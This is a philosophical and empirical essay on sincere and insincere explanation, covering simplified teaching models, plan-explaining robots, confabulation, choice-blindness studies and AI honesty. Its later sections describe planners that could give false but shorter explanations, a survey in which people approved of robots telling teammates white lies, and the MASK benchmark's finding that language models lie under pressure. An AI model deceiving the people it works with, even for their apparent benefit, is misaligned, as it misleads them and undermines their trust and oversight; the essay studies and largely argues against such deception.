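Hinchman (2013), in *Assertion, Sincerity, and Knowledge*, argues that some cases force a choice between the common assumptions that sincerity is a norm of assertion and that sincerity requires people to assert only what they believe or could reasonably believe. He does not say which to give up. Either way, he thinks the norm for informing people requires a speaker to help the audience but does not require her to believe what she says. He goes further than Lackey because he does not even require that it be reasonable for her to believe it. Gaszczyk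 does choose in the case of explanation, keeping belief as the test of sincerity and denying that a proper explanation has to be sincere.

Anyone who thinks a proper explanation must be subjectively truthful has to say either that Stella is sincere or that her explanation is improper. Turri's experiments and Milić's hedge are attempts to show that she is sincere. Calling her explanation improper is less harsh than it sounds, because a weightier duty can override a norm. In Williamson's example, someone shouts "That is your train" without knowing that it is, because the listener has only moments to catch it. Stella might similarly break the norm of explanation to do her duty as a teacher. Tebben keeps the knowledge rule but agrees with Lackey and Gaszczyk that Stella can speak properly without believing what she says.

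Tebben changes the story in a way that makes both of these options harder to defend. His Stella thinks it is irrational to base her beliefs on faith and desperately wishes she could stop, but she can't overcome her upbringing. At home, trying to tell her own children the truth, she says that humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. They object that she doesn't believe it herself. She can't answer them just by saying that the evidence supports evolution, because they want to know why they should accept the evidence when she doesn't. She has to add that evidence is a better guide to the truth than faith in such matters, and then she is defending evolution itself, not a hedged version of it. No school has asked her to speak, so no professional duty overrides the norm. One can still insist that she believes in evolution on some level, or that she should have kept quiet, but her children would probably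 have learned less about human origins if she had told them only what she believed.

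## Simplified explanations the explainer knows to be false

Unlike Stella, who tells her students the truth, some teachers give explanations they know to be false because the truth is too hard for the class. *Lying by explaining* (Gaszczyk and Krogulska, 2024) describes John, a physics teacher at a summer camp for primary school children. He teaches them Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, in which electrons travel around the nucleus in circular orbits. John knows that electrons don't move this way, but he thinks a more accurate model would only confuse the children. They come away with some understanding of the atom.

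Suppose a child asks John why hydrogen gas glows in only a few colours. He answers that the electron in a hydrogen atom can travel only in certain orbits, and gives off light of a particular colour when it drops to a lower one. He expects this to explain the colours to the child, so B_John Expl(child, orbits, colours) holds. But he doesn't believe the electron has such orbits, so B_John orbits does not hold, and the orbits aren't real. Like Mary's story that Tom poured water on the floor, his explanation is neither sincere nor correct.

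Yet much of what the child learns is right. In Bohr's model, an electron in the *n*th orbit has the energy

> E_n = −13.6 / n² electronvolts

A drop from the third orbit to the second releases 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/9) ≈ 1.89 electronvolts (a small unit of energy) as red light, and hydrogen does glow red. Erwin Schrödinger's 1926 model, which replaced Bohr's, gives the same formula for the electron's energies, so the child will be right about the colours. But the child will be wrong about where the electron is, because Schrödinger's model describes it as a cloud of probability with no definite path.

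### Can a falsehood give understanding?

The philosopher Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, argues that some inaccurate models help people understand things because they are inaccurate, not in spite of it. One of her examples is the ideal gas law:

> pV = nRT

It relates the pressure *p*, volume *V* and temperature *T* of an amount *n* of gas, where *R* is a constant. The model behind it treats gas molecules as spheres that do not attract each other, although real molecules are not perfect spheres and do attract each other. Physicists also have a more accurate equation, which they can make as precise as they like by adding terms:

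> pV / nRT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

When a gas is thin, *V* is large and the extra terms are close to zero. Elgin thinks the simple law is then better, not just easier to use. Someone who sees the extra terms will wonder what they are for, while the success of the simple law shows that attraction between molecules hardly matters in such a gas.

Another of her examples is a pair of equations for how predator and prey populations rise and fall. The equations leave out how each species breeds, so they can describe a pattern that foxes and rabbits share with starfish and molluscs. A complete account of each predator and its prey would include so much detail that the pattern would be hard to see.

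Elgin concludes that understanding is not factive, a view she had already defended in *Understanding and The Facts* (2007). She also applies this view to teaching, which she thinks begins with "rough characterizations that properly orient us toward the phenomenon". Gaszczyk's norm, that an explainer should put the audience in a position to understand, relies on the same view, so John can satisfy the norm with a false explanation.

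Defenders of factivity reply that only the true parts of such a model give understanding. Potochnik's *Abandoning Veritism* surveys several versions of this reply and then argues against them. Michael Strevens holds that a false assumption shows which factors make no difference. The molecules aren't spheres, but it is true that their exact shape doesn't matter. Insa Lawler holds that falsehoods can help people reach an understanding without being part of it. Kareem Khalifa requires only that the explanation be approximately true. Defenders of factivity would say that the child in John's lesson understands the colours because she has learned that the electron can have only certain energies, and that the picture of orbits helps her remember this.

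Potochnik objects that if truth were the aim, scientists would replace false assumptions whenever they could, and often they don't. Biologists explain cooperation with game theory, which assumes that strategies spread in proportion to their success, even where more accurate genetic models are available. In Potochnik's view, the false assumption is informative because it shows that the way organisms really inherit traits does not affect the pattern being explained. A defender of factivity can answer that this information is true. Potochnik grants that some requirement of truth can probably be kept, and that explanations need to be accurate in some way. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to emphasise.

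Even if Elgin is right, John's lesson differs from her examples. *The truth about better understanding?*, a reply in defence of factivity, separates her claim that false theories can lead to better ones from her claim that science needs deliberate idealisations. Bohr's atom mainly illustrates the first claim, since Bohr was trying to describe real atoms. More importantly, people who use the ideal gas law know that it idealises. Elgin says that such models represent gases *as if* their molecules were spheres, and that users have to know which features carry over to real gases. She mentions diagrams that draw the Earth's orbit as a long, thin ellipse. The real orbit is nearly a circle, so someone who took the diagram's shape literally would be badly wrong.

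A physicist who knows that the orbits are false and sees that they still give the right colours can learn that the colours don't depend on the electron following such a path. John's pupils can't learn this, because they think the orbits are real. So Elgin's argument supports using false models, but it doesn't show that anyone gains by believing them, and it doesn't excuse insincerity. A physicist who tells a colleague to treat gas molecules as spheres is sincere, since both understand that she doesn't believe the molecules are spheres.

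### Kind and deceptive teachers

John is lying by Marsili's test, just as Stella is. Gaszczyk and Krogulska think he is insincere but not lying, and they ran three experiments to find out whether other people agree.

In a second version of the story, John presents Bohr's model because he wants to deceive his pupils about the real structure of the atom. He teaches exactly the same thing, and the pupils again acquire some understanding. The versions also differ slightly in that the deceptive John knows a better model would mean much more work for him.

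In the first experiment, 60 people read kind versions of two stories, one about the atom and one about evolution, and 60 read deceptive versions. Participants rated whether the teacher was lying, whether he knew his explanation was false, and whether he had explained the subject. The second experiment also tested 120 people, though one person's answers were lost, and used two new stories. In one, a teacher says the planets move around the Sun in circles, although he knows their orbits are ellipses. In the other, a teacher explains motion by Newton's laws, although he knows they are false and that more accurate theories exist.

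| Lesson | Called it lying, kind motive | Called it lying, deceptive motive | Said he explained, kind motive | Said he explained, deceptive motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Atom** | 31.7% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 61.7% |
| **Evolution** | 43.3% | 78.3% | 68.3% | 63.3% |
| **Solar system** | 56.7% | 89.8% | 90.0% | 66.1% |
| **Laws of motion** | 36.7% | 78.0% | 86.7% | 74.6% |

The teacher's motive strongly affected whether people called the lesson a lie. It had less effect on whether they thought he had explained anything, and the difference in the share who thought so was statistically significant only for the atom and the solar system. In all four stories, the more strongly people agreed that the teacher was lying, the less they agreed that he had explained the subject.

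The third experiment had 179 participants, who read about the atom and the laws of motion. Some of them read versions that gave no motive, and everyone could now answer "neither agree nor disagree". On a scale where 1 meant strong agreement that the teacher was lying and 7 strong disagreement, the average was 2.88 for the deceptive motive, 4.08 for the kind one and 4.29 when the story gave none. The last two figures are not reliably different, so people seem to assume that teachers mean well unless they hear otherwise. This time the motive had no clear effect on whether people thought the teacher had explained the subject:

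| Lesson | Kind motive | Deceptive motive | No stated motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Atom** | 74.6% | 70.5% | 84.7% |
| **Laws of motion** | 83.1% | 72.1% | 84.7% |

Nearly a third of participants still called the well-meant lesson about the atom a lie, and more than half said the same of the lesson about the solar system. Gaszczyk and Krogulska suggest that participants may have thought it would be easy to say "ellipse" instead of "circle". If so, people are less forgiving of a falsehood that saves the listener almost no effort.

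The figures for the kind teacher may even be too low. In the first experiment, about a third of the people who read the kind versions did not agree that the teacher knew his explanation was false, although this was in the stories. Someone who thinks John believes in the orbits has no reason to call him a liar. Gaszczyk and Krogulska kept these participants because the main effects were similar without them, but they don't report what share of the others called the explanation lying. Turri had a similar problem with Sebastian.

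Gaszczyk and Krogulska conclude that a definition of lying needs more than insincere assertion, at least in some cases. One could add an intention to deceive, or count an explanation as sincere if it is "true enough". But their participants judged whether John, the teacher, was lying, not whether he was sincere. The results are therefore compatible with John being insincere even though most people don't consider him a liar.

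### How a robot explains its plan

The choice between a long, true explanation and a short, false one also arises for robots that explain their plans. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) consider a person who is puzzled by a robot's plan because their model of the task differs from the robot's.

The robot's planner, the program that chooses its actions, works from a model of the task. The model lists the facts at the start, the goal and the available actions, with what each action costs, requires and changes. The robot chooses the cheapest plan in its own model. If the person's model contains a cheaper plan, or if the robot's plan would not work in it at all, they will wonder what the robot is doing. Model reconciliation means changing the person's model until the robot's plan looks best there too. For simplicity, Chakraborti and colleagues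 assume that the robot already has a copy of the person's model, which in practice it would have to learn. The shortest explanation then comes from a search:

1. The planner breaks both models down into single statements, such as "moving requires a tucked arm".
2. It changes one statement in its copy of the person's model. It may add a statement only if the robot's own model contains it, and delete one only if the robot's own model does not.
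3. It works out the cheapest plan in the changed model. If no plan there is cheaper than the robot's, the changes so far are the explanation.
4. Otherwise it tries other changes. It tries smaller sets of changes before larger ones, so the first set that works is also the shortest.

In symbols, the search stops at a changed model *M* in which the robot's plan π satisfies

> cost(π, M) = the lowest cost of any plan in M

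Their example is Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. To carry a block to another place, it plans to pick up the block, tuck its arm, move and put the block down. A person who doesn't know that the arm must be tucked would leave out that step. The robot can explain its plan with one statement, that moving requires a tucked arm. Once the person accepts this, the robot's plan is also optimal in their model.

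If the robot's model counts as its beliefs, the rule in step 2 has the same effect as the conjunct B_i α, because the robot may tell the person only what is true in its own model. The test in step 3 corresponds to Expl, with "this plan is the best one" as the explanandum.

An explanation that follows the rule can still leave the person with false beliefs. Suppose the person doesn't know that the robot Fetch must crouch to move, or that its tucking action makes it crouch. If they later learn only that moving requires crouching, the plan will puzzle them again, because they will expect a separate crouch. The robot can prevent this by explaining both facts. In four block-stacking problems where the two models differed in ten places, the shortest explanations contained two or three statements, and explanations that would remain valid after any later correction contained three to five. Sreedharan,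 Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, note that the shortest explanations could be called lies by omission, since they may rely on the listener's remaining false beliefs.

### Dropping the constraint

Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without the rule in step 2, a planner could produce explanations that are false in its own model. Every explanation the rule permits would still be available, so the shortest available explanation could only stay the same length or get shorter.

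*Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) gives an example in which a false explanation is shorter than the true one. Two teammates are searching a building after an earthquake, and one takes a roundabout route because rubble blocks the direct one. The other, whose map from before the earthquake shows a direct route through a door on the left, asks about the detour. To explain it truthfully, the first searcher would have to mention every pile of rubble, since mentioning just one would leave the route puzzling. "The door on the left is blocked" would explain the detour in one statement, but it is untrue. Chakraborti and Kambhampati call this a white lie.

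Shvo and colleagues' criterion of minimality favours the lie, and their definition excludes it only through the conjunct B_i α.

Finding a good false explanation may take more computing than finding a good true one. If two models differ in ten statements, a truthful planner has at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of changes to consider. A planner that may change any of, say, 50 statements has 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. Sreedharan and colleagues conclude that telling the truth might be computationally easier. But a search that starts with single changes can stop early if a one-statement lie works, as it does in the door example.

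### The search-and-rescue survey

To find out what people think of such lies, Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to imagine the search in the damaged building. The participants were in three groups:

- 49 imagined that they were explaining their route to a human teammate.
- 50 judged a robot that was explaining its route to a human teammate.
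- 48 imagined that they were explaining their route to a robot teammate.

Participants rated whether it was fine to give the untrue explanation about the door "since it achieves the purpose of the explanation more effectively". Answers leaned towards agreement, most clearly when the listener was a robot, with about 60% of answers positive. Chakraborti and Kambhampati then asked participants to suppose that the team would replay everyone's actions at the end, so the teammate would probably find out. Answers no longer leaned towards agreement, except in the group with a robot teammate.

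Another question was about an accurate explanation that had played no part in choosing the route. The explanation was that the left and right blocks of the building were not connected in the upper part of the map. With a human teammate, more than half the participants approved of this explanation and 15% opposed it. Support was about 10 points higher when a robot gave the explanation and about 20 points higher when a robot received it.

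Whether this explanation is sincere depends on what the teammate wants to know. If he is asking why the long route is best, the missing connection is a real reason, and the searcher believes it. If he is asking how she chose the route, she is giving a true fact that she knows played no part in her choice. For this reason, Sreedharan and colleagues write that one could count explanations constructed after the fact as a form of lying. In a rescue, though, the teammate mostly needs to know where he can walk, which may be why so few people objected.

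The survey is weak evidence that lay people are open to deceptive machines if the deception is guaranteed to help the team, though Sreedharan and colleagues cite it for this claim. Support was strongest for people misleading robots rather than the reverse. The question also told participants that the lie would work better, and none of them imagined being the person who hears it. They might have felt differently about a false explanation if they had to use it to find their own way through the building.

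### Motive, disclosure and correction

A good motive changes what people think of the explainer, but not what the listener believes. The kind John and the deceptive John teach the same lesson, and the children picture the same orbits. Listeners usually can't check the motive, so if they assume that teachers mean well, as the third experiment suggests, they will trust the deceptive John as much as the kind one.

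A well-meaning explainer also has to be right about what will help. Suppose a robot falsely tells its teammate that the door is blocked, to steer him toward a route it considers safe, and that route then collapses. The teammate may not try the door, although it would at least get him out of the room. Sreedharan and colleagues say a lie meant to help could go wrong because of faulty sensors or overlooked factors. They think people could be much more critical of a robot whose lie caused harm than of one that made an honest mistake.

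Doctors have long argued about the same question. Chakraborti and Kambhampati report that support for deceiving patients for their own good has fallen considerably among both doctors and patients. They also cite the philosopher Sissela Bok's idea of "cumulative harm". A placebo works only if the patient trusts the doctor, and patients will trust doctors less as they learn that doctors deceive people. Deception may reduce trust in robots in a similar way. Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, say that people commonly believe a robot "will not lie".

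Telling listeners that an explanation is simplified is a better defence than having a good motive for simplifying it. John could tell the children, "This is a simple picture of an atom. Electrons don't really go round in circles, but the picture gives the right colours for hydrogen's light." He would be sincere, because he believes all of this, and saying it would take only a few seconds. As with Stella, it would not be enough to think the caveat without saying it.

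The searcher can do something similar. "Treat that door as blocked" is about as short as the lie, and it is honest as advice. The statement that the two blocks have no connection is also honest, and participants supported it more than the lie. The 2017 planner is limited to a list of rubble or a falsehood partly because it builds explanations out of single facts about the task. A planner that could also describe the building in more general terms would have less need for falsehoods.

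Some false explanations have no useful honest version. If Mary told Bob that the floor was wet *as if* Tom had poured water on it, Bob would still want to know what had really happened. Known falsehoods are hard to defend in general, because the explainer should give an "as if" version whenever it would help the listener nearly as much. Otherwise, whatever the listener gains depends on his believing something false, and it is doubtful that he has gained much understanding. The strongest case for a plain falsehood is a listener who can't yet keep an "as if" in mind, which may be true of John's youngest pupils but isn't true of a rescue worker.

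Teachers can also say that later lessons will correct the simple picture. McKagan, Perkins and Wieman (2007), in *Why we should teach the Bohr model*, looked at how well this works in a physics course for engineering students at the University of Colorado. The course covered Bohr's model and then Schrödinger's. On the final exam, students had to describe a hydrogen atom, including the electron's distance from the nucleus, which is fixed in Bohr's model but spread over a range in Schrödinger's. In the first two semesters, 23% and 29% of students used Bohr's model alone, even though they had just been taught why physicists gave it up. After the teachers connected the models more closely, most students described the atom in Schrödinger's way. McKagan and colleagues consider comparing and contrasting the models a key part of teaching students to do this.

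Gaszczyk and Krogulska cite this study as evidence that starting with a simple false theory may help students understand a better one later. McKagan and colleagues wanted to compare their course with one that left out Bohr's model, but they couldn't persuade any modern physics instructor at the university to omit it. Their results therefore show that Bohr's model need not prevent students from learning Schrödinger's, but not that it helps them. Also, a child from the summer camp who never takes physics again may believe in the orbits for life.

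The prospect that the listener will later learn the truth helps justify John's lesson, but it made people less willing to approve of the lie about the door when the listener was human. One likely reason is that John has nothing to hide. He expects some of his pupils to learn about Schrödinger's atom one day and would presumably be pleased if they did, whereas the searcher's teammate finds out only because someone replays the recording.

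## Sincere but mistaken explanations of one's own behaviour

John, the physics teacher, knows that his explanation is false. In the case where Mary saw Tom with a bucket, she sincerely gives a false explanation, but she was asleep when the floor got wet. People can also be sincerely wrong about why they made a choice, even seconds after making it.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

The best-known evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson. In one study, interviewers posing as market researchers showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. People chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, almost everyone said no, usually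 with a worried glance, as if they had misunderstood the question or doubted the interviewer's sanity.

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word association task. Some of the pairs hinted at later answers. For example, students who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, such hints raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box.

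Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own responses by judging what would plausibly cause them, not by remembering what went on in their minds. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people may have asked himself why people generally enjoy parties, then checked that no one he strongly disliked was there.

If this is right, an outsider should be able to explain a person's judgements about as well as the person can. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a long file about a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre. They varied five things, including whether the woman was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk and whether participants expected to meet her. Participants rated her and said how each factor had influenced their ratings. Outsiders who had not seen the file guessed how such factors would influence ratings.

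| Judgement of the applicant | Correlation between participants' reports and the real effects | Correlation between participants' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Intelligence** | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| **Likeability** | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| **Sympathy for clients** | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| **Flexibility** | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Participants and outsiders were both right about what had shaped the participants' view of her intelligence, but both groups were wrong about the other three judgements in much the same way.

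Other psychologists objected to the statistics, reanalysed these data and found evidence that participants had some access to their reasons. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that Nisbett and Wilson had reviewed earlier research selectively, and that participants may have been responding to cues about what the experimenters expected. They also rejected the comparison with outsiders as a test, because a participant who remembers her reasons may give the same answer as an outsider who guesses them.

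Nisbett and Wilson admitted that the shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, in which case some of the denials were insincere. They also said they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with the causes of that process. Suppose a shopper compares the pairs, finds that the last one seems sheerest and chooses it for that reason. She may report this correctly without knowing that the pair's position made it seem sheerest. Her explanation would be incomplete and wrong about the stockings, but right about how she decided. The stocking study can't rule this out, because the interviewers knew only where the pairs lay and which one each person chose.

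### The swapped photographs

By the late 1980s this debate had stalled, partly because nobody could say what a genuine report of one's own reasons would look like. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) elicited reports that could not be genuine. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. In three of these trials, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

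Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when swaps they identified in later interviews were included. Participants with unlimited time to choose noticed somewhat more swaps than those given two or five seconds, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference.

Some people gave reasons that fitted only the face they had rejected, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn. Many reasons could have applied to either face. Raters who didn't know which trials involved a swap found the reasons for swapped photographs just as detailed, emotional and confident as the rest. In the interviews, experimenters described a study with swapped faces to participants who had noticed nothing, and 84% said they would have noticed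 such a swap.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, repeated the procedure with 80 people, who detected 27.5% of the swaps. This time the researchers compared the wording of the reasons by computer, and again found very few differences between swapped and unswapped trials. The same group also swapped jams and teas, and reported in *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) that people noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

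### Silence is not always blindness

Someone who says nothing about a swap may still have noticed it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes two experiments that tested this. In the first, 41 people chose the more beautiful of two photographs on a computer, and in 8 of 30 trials the computer displayed the one they had rejected. They saw it for five seconds before explaining their choice. They objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. But when the experimenters later revealed the trick and showed them all the pairs, the participants identified 84% of the swaps, with few false alarms. Their pupils also widened more after swaps, including those they hadn't mentioned, than in ordinary trials.

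Ten participants never objected during the experiment, but all ten said afterwards that they had noticed swaps. Nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for choosing the picture on the screen. If so, those eight were not sincerely mistaken, because they knew they were justifying a choice they hadn't made.

This is a serious problem for treating every unreported swap as a sincere mistake, but it doesn't show that most of Johansson and colleagues' participants were pretending. Petter Johansson told the research digest of the British Psychological Society that the interviews had ruled out the possibility that participants kept quiet merely for fear of saying something odd. His team also let participants who suspected something look through their photographs, and counted every swapped one they picked out as detected. Even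 so, only 26% of the swaps were detected. In the newer experiment, 30 of the 41 participants mentioned the swaps before anyone told them about the trick. The swaps were probably easier to notice in that experiment because it used eight of them, five seconds of viewing and no sleight of hand.

Social pressure also affects whether people report a swap. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, staged a computer crash in the middle of the task and had an actor play the researcher who fixed it. When he seemed incompetent, 44% of participants reported the next swap, compared with 11% when he seemed competent and 13% when there was no crash. In two further experiments, casting doubt on the researchers before the task began also raised reporting of the first swap. The effect faded in later trials. People seem to assume that experimenters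 don't make mistakes, which could lead them to doubt their own memory or to keep quiet. People who doubt their memory may then explain the wrong photograph sincerely, unlike those who keep quiet, but the reporting rates don't distinguish between the two groups.

Marchant and colleagues also cite a 2013 study in which detection rose from 33% to 80% when an interviewer first helped people recall how they had chosen. So people may often be able to know more about their choices than they report when simply asked why.

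### Confabulation

Psychologists use the term "confabulation" for giving a false account of one's own past or behaviour without realising it is false. The term is most familiar from brain disorders such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which impairs memory and in which patients may say things that are plainly untrue. Healthy people's confabulations are harder to recognise because they are usually plausible. Confabulating differs from lying, and from inventing a reason just to have something to say, because the confabulator believes the account.

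Suppose a shopper called Ruth picks the stockings on the right and says she chose them for their fine knit. She believes that this pair has a finer knit than the others and expects this to explain her choice to the interviewer. Both conjuncts of Shvo and colleagues' definition hold:

> B_Ruth Expl(interviewer, knit, choice) ∧ B_Ruth knit

The stronger definition also requires her to believe that the knit caused her choice, and she does. Her explanation is therefore subjectively truthful under both definitions, even though all four pairs have the same knit. Both definitions apply to beliefs about oneself in the same way as to beliefs about other things, such as a wet floor.

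When the photographs are swapped, a man who chose a blonde woman may be handed the picture of a dark-haired woman and say he chose her for her dark hair. His explanans, that she has dark hair, is true, but the explanandum is false because he never chose her. No cause he could name would make the explanation correct. He is still being subjectively truthful if he hasn't noticed the swap.

If he has noticed but thinks the experimenter hasn't, he can meet the original definition too. He believes the woman has dark hair, and he expects the experimenter to keep believing he chose her. Only the stronger definition rules out his answer, because he can't believe that her hair caused a choice he knows he didn't make.

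### Why the true cause can be hard to believe

People may miss the real cause of a judgement because it doesn't occur to them or seems implausible. In *Explaining Our Own Beliefs*, the philosopher Jones (2002) describes another obstacle, which remains even if somebody points out the cause. He argues that people can't fully hold a belief while convinced that something other than evidence explains why they hold it. The more convinced they are of such an explanation, the weaker the belief becomes.

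Jones imagines a Mr Scarlet, who says he believes it will be sunny tomorrow because he wants to have a picnic. Listeners would assume he was joking or didn't really expect sunshine. They would accept the same explanation from someone else, who might say Mr Scarlet's belief was wishful thinking.

Jones's main argument has three steps:

1. To regard something as one's own belief is to regard it as an attempt to get the matter right.
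2. To explain it by a wish, a mood or one's upbringing is to regard it as serving some other aim, or none.
3. Nobody can fully take both views of the same belief at once.

He contrasts beliefs with guesses. A quiz contestant can say she guessed "1760" because time was running out, but she can't say she *believes* it for that reason.

Jones also cites interviews in which biochemists attribute their own position in a dispute to the experiments, and their opponents' position to strong personalities or too much investment in a theory. This is weak support for his claim, since people also have ordinary motives for describing themselves as reasonable. The argument from the nature of belief is stronger, but it makes the claim hard to test. If someone insists that evidence has nothing to do with a belief she holds, Jones replies that her state isn't really a belief.

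Nisbett and Bellows's experiment shows how Jones's claim affects self-explanation. Earlier research had found that people rate someone more favourably if they expect to meet her. Suppose this expectation leads a participant to believe that the applicant would be sympathetic to clients. The correct explanation is then "I believe she'd be sympathetic because I'm about to meet her." If Jones is right, the participant can't comfortably accept this explanation and keep the belief. As she comes to accept it, she starts to doubt that the applicant is sympathetic. Once she has given up the belief, she can sincerely say "I *thought* she was sympathetic because I was going to meet her", since Jones's claim doesn't cover past beliefs. But while she holds the belief, most of the explanations she can sincerely give cite evidence, whether or not they are correct.

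Jones accepts, however, that evidence can be only part of the explanation, so the participant could admit that the coming meeting had made her look for the applicant's good points. He also exempts matters of taste from the claim. People can say that they find a dish delicious only because they grew up in Texas, and still enjoy it. If attractiveness is a matter of taste, Jones's argument allows people to accept odd explanations of why they prefer a face. The stockings case is different because the interviewers asked which pair was the best quality. Ruth would find it hard to keep believing her pair was the best if she accepted that she thought so only because it was on the right.

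### What evidence a self-explanation needs

Ruth clearly follows Grice's rule about belief, but whether she follows his rule about evidence depends on what she is claiming. She has looked at and felt the stockings, so she has some evidence about the knit, even though she has misjudged it. She has much less evidence that the knit *caused* her choice, perhaps only a general idea of what people like in stockings.

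Under Nisbett and Wilson's demanding test, a person counts as aware of an influence only if her report is more accurate than that of an outsider with a general description of the situation. The same test could be applied to an AI system that explains its own answers. But Grice's rule requires adequate evidence, not special insight. In the job-applicant study, a general idea of what makes someone seem intelligent was a very good guide to what had influenced participants' judgments, while a general idea of what makes someone likeable was no guide at all. The participants presumably couldn't tell which idea was reliable, since they answered both questions in the same way.

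Blaming Ruth for her first answer would be harsh, as few people have heard of position effects. Her answer to the follow-up question is harder to defend. Saying that position made no difference implies that she would have chosen the same pair if it had been on the left, but she has never tested this. She could do so by choosing again several times, with the interviewer shuffling the pairs before each choice. Without such a test, she could say "I don't think so, but I can't be sure."

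Whether a sincere explanation is correct matters more when the listener will act on it. Suppose the landlord turned down an applicant because she has children, but sincerely believes that her low income was the reason. He meets even the stronger definition, but a higher income won't change his decision. She needs an explanation that predicts what he will do if her circumstances change, and his sincerity doesn't guarantee that. He can get some evidence by checking whether he has accepted childless tenants with similar incomes. If he has, he should be less confident in saying that income was the reason.

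It would be unreasonable to expect this much checking from someone explaining why she ordered the soup. But someone who makes decisions about others, and knows how easily people misread their own motives, owes them either some evidence about the cause or an expression of uncertainty, such as "your income is below my limit, and I think that's why I refused".

Speakers can also avoid claiming a cause by saying "this is a good reason to choose it" instead of "this is why I chose it." The first statement needs evidence only about the thing chosen, while the second is a claim about the speaker's past. People can easily confuse the two when asked "why did you choose it?", because an answer such as "it has a fine knit" could mean either. The rescue worker relied on the same ambiguity when she explained her detour by a missing connection that had played no part in her planning.

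Jones doubts that people explaining their own beliefs can fully separate a belief's justification from the explanation of why they hold it. He imagines a Ms Rust who says that her belief is justified but that the explanation of why she holds it is a separate matter. He would ask her whether she would give up the belief if she lost the justification. If she would, the justification is part of the explanation. If she wouldn't, her belief doesn't depend on the justification, and Jones predicts that she will begin to doubt the belief once she accepts this.

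Choices are easier to explain than beliefs, because nobody has to think that a choice aimed at the truth. A shopper can say that she grabbed the nearest kettle and that it happens to have the best guarantee. Jones also allows that people may have no explanation for a belief, so they can always say "I don't know why I think so". Someone holding a swapped photograph could say "I'm not sure what made me choose, but I like her eyes", and the remark about her eyes would be true whichever photograph he had originally picked.

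## What would count as an AI system believing its explanation

A test of sincerity compares what a speaker says with what the speaker believes. Ruth was wrong about why she chose her stockings, but nobody doubted that she had beliefs about it. Whether an AI system has beliefs about why it gave an answer is open to doubt. The systems at issue are mostly language models, programs that learn to predict text and that companies then train to answer questions. If a user asks Anthropic's model Claude why it gave an answer, it will usually offer a reason in fluent English, whether or not anything in the model amounts to believing that reason.

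Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define two standards for such systems:

- **Truthful:** if the system states *S*, then *S* is true.
- **Honest:** if the system states *S*, then it believes *S*.

Honesty in this sense is the conjunct B_i α, applied to everything the system states. Evans and colleagues would rather enforce truthfulness than honesty, partly because people can check whether a statement is true without deciding what it means for a machine to believe something. They also worry that if training rewards a system both for honesty and for making some false statement, the system could meet both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. Such a system would still count as subjectively truthful, because it would believe what it said.

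They also distinguish two kinds of explanation a system might give for a statement. A rationalising explanation gives reasons to believe the statement, such as evidence or a proof. A process explanation describes how the system came to believe it. Suppose a model states that a mushroom is poisonous. It could give a rationalising explanation by pointing to the white gills and the ring on the stem, or a process explanation by saying that it found the species on Wikipedia.

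Anyone holding the mushroom can check the gills, but checking the remark about Wikipedia requires a record of what the model did. Truthfulness therefore largely loses its main advantage over honesty in process explanations, because the facts they describe are as hidden as the model's beliefs.

The two explanations also require different beliefs. The model needs beliefs about mushrooms to point to the gills sincerely, but to mention Wikipedia sincerely it must believe something about itself, namely that looking the species up caused its answer. A model could have many beliefs about mushrooms without having any about where its answers come from.

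### Comparing answers with and without pressure

One way to attribute beliefs to a model is to look for answers that stay the same when it has no reason to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to measure honesty. It first elicits a model's belief, then pressures the model to lie and checks whether it contradicts that belief. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which uses the benchmark, describes it as having more than 1,500 examples with six kinds of pressure. Some prompts make it convenient for the model to deny a well-known fact. Others ask it to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, make up statistics or stand by something false it has already said.

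Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Most leading models at the time did well on existing tests of truthfulness but had a substantial tendency to lie under pressure. These results are from early 2025, so they are weak evidence of how honest the models of late 2026 are. But they show that accuracy and honesty are separate qualities, and that a machine, like Mary, can have one without the other.

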